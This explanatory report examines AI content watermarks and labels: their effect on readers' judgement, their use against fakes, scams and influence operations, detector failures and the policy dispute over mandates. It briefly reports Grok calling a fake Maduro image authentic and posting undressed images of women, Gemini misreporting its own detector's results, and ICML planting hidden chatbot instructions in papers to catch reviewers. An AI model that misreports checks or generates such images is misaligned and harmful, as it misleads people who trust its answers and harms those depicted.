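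Those experiments used only misleading posts, so they could not show how people respond to labels on true claims. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge true and false claims, some with AI images and some with photographs. People recognised false claims with AI images as false 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs.

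Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with d′, which compares how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones, and found that it fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. For someone with no general bias towards belief or doubt, that is roughly a drop from 59% to 58% of claims judged correctly. The drop is tiny and barely statistically significant, but a policy against misinformation should improve people's judgment.

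Other experiments support the finding that labels hurt true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study of 11,044 participants, found that labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports the same for headlines, including some written by people, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. In an experiment with science posts described by The Debrief, labels reduced trust in correct information and made false information more credible. The effect on false information is unusual, and the experiment had only just over 400 participants.

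### Does unlabelled content seem more authentic?

Labelling some AI images may lead people to assume that unlabelled images are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, six of them with AI images, and judged whether the events had really happened. One group saw no labels, and the others saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, labelling reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.091 and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019.

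The gain is only a fifth of the loss, but it applies to many more images when platforms miss most AI content. If a platform labels a share q of its AI images, the average change in how authentic its AI images seem is

−0.091q + 0.019(1 − q)

By this estimate, labels make the average AI image look less real only if they cover more than about 17% of AI images. In the March 2026 audit by Indicator, Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images, so its labels could have made the average one look slightly more real.

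The estimate assumes that the gain is just as large when labels are rare, which is doubtful. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found weak evidence that the gain came mainly from the genuine photographs. The gain for unlabelled AI images was only 0.011, which could have been due to chance. Using that figure lowers the threshold to about 11%. With either figure, wider coverage improves the balance, and a legal duty on platforms to read marks could help more than a better-worded label.

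### Sharing, persuasion and engagement

A label that makes people doubt a post may not stop them from sharing it. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. Labels that called the image manipulated or false did reduce willingness to share in the first experiment, but a mark alone cannot justify such a label because it shows only that AI was used.

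Labels do not make arguments less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that labels on text made it seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

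Labels affect personal posts differently. *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen) reports two experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 people saw identical posts with different labels. The table shows how much emotional engagement fell compared with posts labelled "human-created".

| Kind of post | Label "AI-enhanced" | Label "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | about 24 points | about 46 points |
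| Factual, such as a product description | about 13 points | about 27 points |

People probably react more strongly here because they follow an influencer for the person, whereas a policy argument can be good whoever wrote it.

All these effects depend on people noticing the label. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engage with its AI labels. More people may have seen a label without tapping it, but participants in an experiment surely notice labels more often than people scrolling on a phone. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would move its AI labels to a more prominent place, directly below the video.

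### Training data, newsrooms and work

Some other uses of marks, such as filtering training data, don't require readers to change their behaviour. AI models can get worse when developers train them on AI output. Few people who post a chatbot's text online are trying to get it into a training set, so few would remove the mark to evade a filter. A company can look for its own mark without sharing the key, and if it flags a human-written page by mistake, it loses only that page.

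If 20% of the pages a company collects come from its own chatbot, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest reduces that share to about 5%. With the 39% detection rate from the test of the public SynthID-Text, the share falls only to about 13%. Other companies' output passes through unless they share their detectors. The evidence for this use is mostly indirect. Rijsbosch and colleagues noticed that many of the companies that marked images early also run a search engine or media platform, and suggest that these companies marked images partly to keep their platforms and training data clean.

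Newsrooms can use marks to catch honest mistakes. A reader who sends in a picture may not know that it is AI-generated, and finding a mark can stop an editor from publishing it. If the picture has passed through social media, its metadata is probably gone, so the check depends on a watermark. The benchmark results suggest that a good image watermark will usually survive the compression. If the check finds no mark, the editor still has to trace the source as usual.

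An editor may not want to send an unpublished article to an AI company for checking. *VOW* (2026) proposes a method that would let the company check documents an organisation already holds without seeing the text. The organisation would get a record that an outsider could verify later. A law firm or public authority could use the same method to check whether its staff followed its rules on AI.

At work, a mark can reveal AI use that an employee forgot or preferred not to mention. Employees have a reason to keep quiet. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who trusted people less after those people disclosed using AI, even if the participants had already suspected it. If a mark causes the same loss of trust, some employees who would otherwise leave marks alone will look for ways to remove them.

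A simple check can still catch careless people. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid instructions for chatbots in the papers they sent to reviewers, according to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026). This helped them find reviewers who had used AI against the rules, although anyone who knew about the trick could have avoided it. A watermark would catch such people without hidden instructions. But as Delbianco and colleagues point out, it would not prove who submitted or endorsed the text, so a watermark in a team's report does not identify the colleague who used the chatbot.

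### When people's own writing carries the mark

Claude's text watermark is on by default, and users cannot switch it off. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) notes that Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but Anthropic's newer models mark everything they write, including translations and thorough edits of people's own drafts.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often its detector would flag such texts. Nemecek and colleagues call for providers to release detectors that give a score, so that outsiders can measure this. They also call for a dispute process that doesn't depend on the provider alone. At present, a writer can challenge an unfair result only through the company that produced it.

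The researchers found little sign of the quality loss that many users feared. In 500 pairs of prose answers per model, the watermark changed the text no more than an ordinary rerun of the model did. On programming problems, one model solved 61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The other solved 60.7% with the watermark, a small but real drop from 63.8% without it. These results come from the public version of SynthID-Text, and Claude's settings may differ.

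Anthropic says its mark cannot identify a user, but outsiders cannot confirm this. A provider could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matched, and the text would look no different. Even a mark that identifies nobody can reveal something about a person who posts under their own name. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* warns that anyone able to scan a person's public posts for the mark could learn which topics that person needs AI help with, and use this for phishing or to damage the person's reputation.

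In the Copenhagen experiments, readers penalised "AI-generated" emotional posts about 22 points more than "AI-enhanced" ones. With a crude label, someone whose personal essay is marked only because Claude translated it could suffer the larger penalty for work that is mostly their own. A platform could reduce this harm by letting authors explain how they used AI, though the wording of the explanation matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which people responded better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money.

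## What marking achieves against determined adversaries

Someone who wants to hide the use of AI can choose a model that does not mark its output, remove the mark, or leave it in place and hope that nobody checks. Leaving it takes no effort, and people trying to deceive others leave the mark in place surprisingly often.

### Who has a reason to avoid a mark

The table compares the options for four kinds of adversary in general terms.

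| Adversary | Leaving the mark | Removing the mark | Using an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student hiding AI use | Risky if the university has access to the right detector | Takes time for every essay, and the student cannot check the result | Cheap, since an essay does not need the best model |
| Fraudster | Usually safe, because victims rarely check | Cheap with software, but seldom worth the trouble | Cheap for an organised group |
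| Maker of sexual deepfakes | Hardly affects the harm, but may help investigators | Cheap with software | Often necessary, because many services refuse such requests |
| State influence operation | Fact-checkers may expose the content | Easy to automate | Affordable, and some operations already do it |

A student's essay is one of the few texts that someone has a reason to check and may have the means to check. Students outside the EU can avoid a watermark more easily by switching to ChatGPT, whose text normally has none there, than by rewriting every essay. The rush for removal tools in August 2026 shows that some people will go to a lot of trouble to avoid a mark, but it doesn't show how many of them were students.

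Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, think an estimated probability of AI authorship may be good enough in education because the stakes are lower. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, doubts that even a 1% false-alarm rate would be low enough. Srinivasan's case is stronger, because a falsely accused student can lose a degree.

Fraudsters rarely need to hide a mark. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scams that very likely originated in Cambodia. In one, scammers posing as a dating agency for Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. They used ChatGPT to make the agency's logo, a picture of a receptionist and many of the messages. In the other, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar association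 membership card. Both groups moved their victims to private messaging apps, where nobody was likely to check a picture for a mark. Most chat messages are also too short to need a watermark under the EU code.

Some scammers disguise their use of AI from people rather than from detectors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network that asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which internet users had been discussing for months as a sign of AI writing. If dating sites or banks began to check for watermarks, such groups would probably adapt to that too.

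*Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024) points out that a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. In January 2026 users of X were getting the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results from its own account, so nobody needed a detector to see that AI had made them. A mark may still help the police by showing which company to ask for records, unless the picture was made with an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

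State influence operations have the staff and money to avoid marks. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user's status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running locally. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

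Other operations use mainstream services. OpenAI found that the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram. In 2026 a group that was probably Chinese used ChatGPT to make comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. One account that used the hashtag of the Takaichi campaign listed four of its five cartoons on the art site Pixiv as AI-generated.

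Exposure can change what such groups do. The Russian operation Stop News made far fewer AI images after OpenAI and Meta had reported on it, but OpenAI later found it using other companies' tools to make videos. A persistent group may therefore switch to another company's tools if one company marks its output effectively.

### Fakes that a watermark exposed

In January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within 20 minutes of the announcement, a man in Spain who calls himself Ian Weber had made a fake picture of the arrest with Google's image generator, cropped out the visible Gemini logo and posted it on X, where it later got millions of views. He told the news agency AFP that he wanted to see whether an account with fewer than 78 followers could make a picture go viral (Malay Mail, 2026).

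AFP and other agencies soon used Google's invisible SynthID watermark, which was still in the picture, to show that it was fake. But the picture kept spreading. Grok told some users that it was authentic, and Weber's own comment that he had made it with AI got almost no response.

Another fake of Maduro's capture looked like a photograph of a television screen, which made it harder to check. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that a clearer copy still contained the SynthID watermark, though only in small areas. In March, Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, found the watermark in a heavily reprocessed picture that Taiwanese media had used in stories about Maduro's distress in prison. Checking for the watermark before publication could have stopped those newsrooms from using the picture.

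In July 2026 a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral. A SynthID watermark showed that the image came from OpenAI's tools, according to *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026). The watermark had survived screenshots on Reddit and X. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* treats this as SynthID's first big success, although SynthID had exposed the Maduro picture six months earlier.

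The fact-checking site Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its articles on fake images, but advises against relying on it alone. These articles do not show what share of all fakes carry a mark, because unmarked fakes are harder to expose and may never be reported.

Visible marks did less well in a series of AI videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers. The German broadcaster DW traced dozens of them to one TikTok account, whose most popular clip had more than 2.1 million views. The account reached this audience even though some of its videos still carried the logo of OpenAI's Sora. An AFP analysis published by GADMO, a German-Austrian fact-checking network, found other soldier videos from which the logo seemed to have disappeared. Ukraine's centre against disinformation attributed a set of videos of soldiers surrendering near Pokrovsk to a coordinated Russian campaign, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated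 Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025).

### Detectors that gave the wrong answer

A mark does not help if the tool that checks for it fails. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored photograph of a crying woman that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the picture contained signs of Google's AI tools, but in the third test answered that Google's AI had not made it.

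In July, Lead Stories (2026) found a repeatable fault in Gemini's watermark detection. When its staff uploaded an unmarked image before a watermarked video, Gemini missed the video's watermark. They suspected that the fault came from putting the detector inside a chatbot, where the model can misreport the detector's result.

On 7 October, Google opened a separate public website for checking images and videos. It covers only content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). Novak also showed Gemini a wholly AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini wrongly identified it as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added.

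Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported the opposite error. Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Some of the results could have been right, because a politician may not know that a member of staff used an AI editing tool, but a voter who saw the results could not have told whether they were correct.

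### What a missing mark means

Suppose half of 2,000 images are AI-made, 90% of the AI images carry a readable mark, and no real photograph does. The unmarked images are then 1,000 real photographs and 100 AI images, so an unmarked image has about a 9% chance of being AI-made. If adversaries made the AI images and left marks on only 20% of them, 800 of the 1,800 unmarked images are AI-made, or about 44%.

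In general, if a is the share of images that are AI-made and m is the share of those that carry a readable mark, then

Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made = a(1 − m) / (a(1 − m) + 1 − a)

A reader who has learned that unmarked pictures are usually real may apply the 9% figure to a picture that an adversary has chosen to spread. The right figure for that picture is nearer 44%, so checking it for a mark hardly helps.

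A low average risk can hide the danger from adversaries. Suppose adversaries made only 100 of the 1,000 AI images, and ordinary users made the other 900. At the same marking rates, 80 of the adversaries' images and 90 of the ordinary users' would be unmarked. An unmarked image would then have only a 15% chance of being AI-made, but adversaries would have made 47% of the unmarked AI images, despite making only 10% of all AI images. The better marking works with ordinary users, the larger the share of unmarked AI images that come from adversaries.

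*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports a test of 200 images made with a new OpenAI model and posted on X in late April 2026, along with 200 older photographs. OpenAI's tool found a watermark in 36 of the AI images and in none of the photographs. X had removed the metadata from all the AI images. Of the 364 unmarked images, 164 (45%) were AI-made, almost exactly the figure in the example with adversaries.

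These people may not have removed any watermarks. The first watermarks appeared in images posted on 25 April, so OpenAI probably hadn't begun to add them before then. From that day on, 36 of 55 images (65%) had one. At that rate, if there were as many AI images as photographs, an unmarked image would have a 26% chance of being AI-made. The share of newly made images with watermarks may have been higher, since people can post images days after making them.

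Some AI models add no mark, so a picture without one can still be unaltered AI output. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) therefore goes too far when it treats a missing mark as evidence that an object either did not come from AI or was altered afterwards. A checking tool would mislead fewer people if it reported "no mark from these companies" and named the companies.

After the hoax, McConnell's office released an official photograph of him, and people suspected that it was AI-generated too. PolitiFact turned to an expert, who attributed the photograph's odd framing to a simple crop. The absence of a mark did not help establish that the photograph was real, because a careful fake would also have been unmarked.

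### Printer tracking dots

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots, barely visible without magnification, to every page. The pattern encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers introduced such codes because governments feared that people would counterfeit money with colour copiers and printers. In 2004 the press reported that Dutch police were using printer codes to investigate a gang that forged train tickets.

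The best-known example, the Reality Winner case, is weaker evidence than people often assume. Winner, an American contractor, leaked a secret report on Russian hacking in 2017. After a news site published a scan, outside experts used the tracking dots to work out which printer had produced it and when, but the FBI had already arrested her. According to the FBI's affidavit, an internal audit showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site from a work computer. The dots could have confirmed this, but the affidavit does not mention them.

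The printer dots nonetheless had several advantages over AI marks. Few people knew about the dots for years, so forgers had no reason to look for a way round them, whereas marking laws make AI marks public knowledge. Forgers could not download a colour printer that lacked the dots, but anyone can download a free AI model that does not mark its output. The dots also identify a single machine, which investigators can trace to a buyer or an office, while Claude's watermark identifies only the provider.

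Investigators also did not need to draw conclusions from a page without dots. They could follow up the pages where they found a code and use other evidence for the rest. AI marks can help in the same way. But if they identified users as the dots identify printers, they could expose whistleblowers and dissidents as well as forgers. The dots carry the same risk, so researchers in Dresden published a method for hiding them in 2018.

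### The dispute over mandates

Gleichauf and Geer judge watermarks by the standards of computer security. They argue that a defence should not fail silently, as a watermark does when someone removes it. They also complain that nobody had defined whom the marks were supposed to stop. Without such a definition, it is hard to tell whether a mark that a student can defeat is a failure. The EU code has since gone some way towards one by separating everyday handling from deliberate attack.

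Gleichauf and Geer's strongest objection is that a law cannot make unwilling developers take part. Large companies may comply, but people will still have open-source models, and hostile states may forge their enemies' marks. Gleichauf and Geer advised lawmakers in 2024 not to make choices that would be hard to reverse.

Lisinska and Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, add that the harm often has little to do with AI. A voice impersonator can record a fake speech, and a person can write a false news story. Even successful labelling does not make anyone accountable for spreading the content. A mandate could also make honest AI-assisted work look unreliable while human falsehoods go unlabelled.

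Defenders of marking set a lower goal for it. Srinivasan considers it realistic to make evasion harder for all but the most sophisticated people, so that most AI content remains identifiable. He accepts that marks will be of limited use in emergencies and elections, when malicious people could choose unmarked models. Gowal and colleagues at Google also concede that their watermark alone will not solve misinformation or impersonation.

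The two sides therefore agree on much of what marks can do. They disagree about how much harm careless people cause, and whether catching them justifies imposing a duty on everyone. The Maduro case suggests that Srinivasan was slightly too pessimistic about emergencies, because the mark helped fact-checkers while the news was still fresh. It also supports the critics, because the fake kept spreading after the fact-checkers had exposed it. Srinivasan's point that evasion takes technical skill is weaker now that removal programs and good open-weight models have spread.

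Google and OpenAI had watermarked the Maduro and McConnell images before the European and Californian duties began to apply in August 2026, so the cases are good evidence for marking but not for making it compulsory. A mandate is worth the burden only if it leads companies to mark output they would otherwise have left unmarked, and it is too early to tell how many have started marking because of the new duties.

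The evidence justifies a duty to mark images better as help for fact-checkers and investigators than as protection against scams or sexual deepfakes.

### Signing authentic content

Muffett would rather mark authentic content than fakes because there are far more fakes. Lisinska and Castro also favour voluntary labels on trustworthy content, because losing one does less harm than losing a warning on a fake. People may doubt a government notice for a while if its signature is lost, but they may believe a fake without its warning. Whoever signs an authentic picture also wants the signature to survive, whereas the maker of a fake wants the mark gone.

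But signatures also have a missing-mark problem. Suppose half of a set of images are real, 5% of the real ones have a valid signature, and none of the fakes do. An unsigned image then has a 51% chance of being fake, up from 50% before the check. If 90% of the real images had signatures, the chance would be 91%. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that an image is fake until almost all real images are signed, and treating it as suspicious before then would mainly hurt people with older phones and witnesses who need to stay anonymous.

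Signing works sooner for a single organisation. If a senator's office signed every photograph it released, people could check whether a picture came from the office, though they would still have to trust the office itself.

### Provider records and other detectors

A provider can also keep a copy of everything its system generates and compare suspicious content with those copies. Srinivasan calls this retrieval-based detection. The comparison can look for similar meaning instead of identical words, so it may recognise paraphrased text that has lost its watermark. But the provider would have to store all its users' output indefinitely, including private letters and medical questions, and the records would not cover text from open-weight models that people run themselves.

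Records of how people use a service can reveal more than a mark does. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because somebody asked ChatGPT to edit its status reports. The posts OpenAI then found online did not appear to come from its models, so an OpenAI watermark could not have exposed them. By October 2025 the company had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Relying on usage records works only if adversaries use the service carelessly and the company looks at what they write.

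Detectors that look for signs of AI generation need no cooperation from the provider. In Ali's test, one commercial detector found 84% of the 200 AI images and wrongly flagged none of the photographs. When Ali counted an image as AI-generated if at least two of five tools flagged it, with the watermark check as one of the five, detection rose to 91.5%, but 2% of the photographs were wrongly flagged. Whenever the watermark check found a mark, at least one other tool also recognised the image. But the commercial detector seems to have already covered the new OpenAI model, and Srinivasan expects such tools to do worse as AI output becomes more realistic.

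### Acting against the harm

Some measures work whether or not content has a mark. Lisinska and Castro recommend laws against sharing sexual images, real or fake, without consent. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim does not have to prove that AI made the picture or which model was used.

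Cutting off the audience can help more against fraud and propaganda than identifying the content. OpenAI found that AI-written posts from the same batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending mainly on how popular the accounts were. Paid advertisements brought in many of the dating scam's victims, so an advertising platform could have stopped the scam without checking any pictures for a watermark. In the campaign against Takaichi, platforms closed almost 200 accounts within days, by the operator's own count, and the posts OpenAI could find had very few views.

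These measures have limits too. A platform may remove a sexual deepfake only after the victim's classmates have seen it, and the police may be unable to reach a scammer in another country. Blocked scammers also try again. After WhatsApp banned one network's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.
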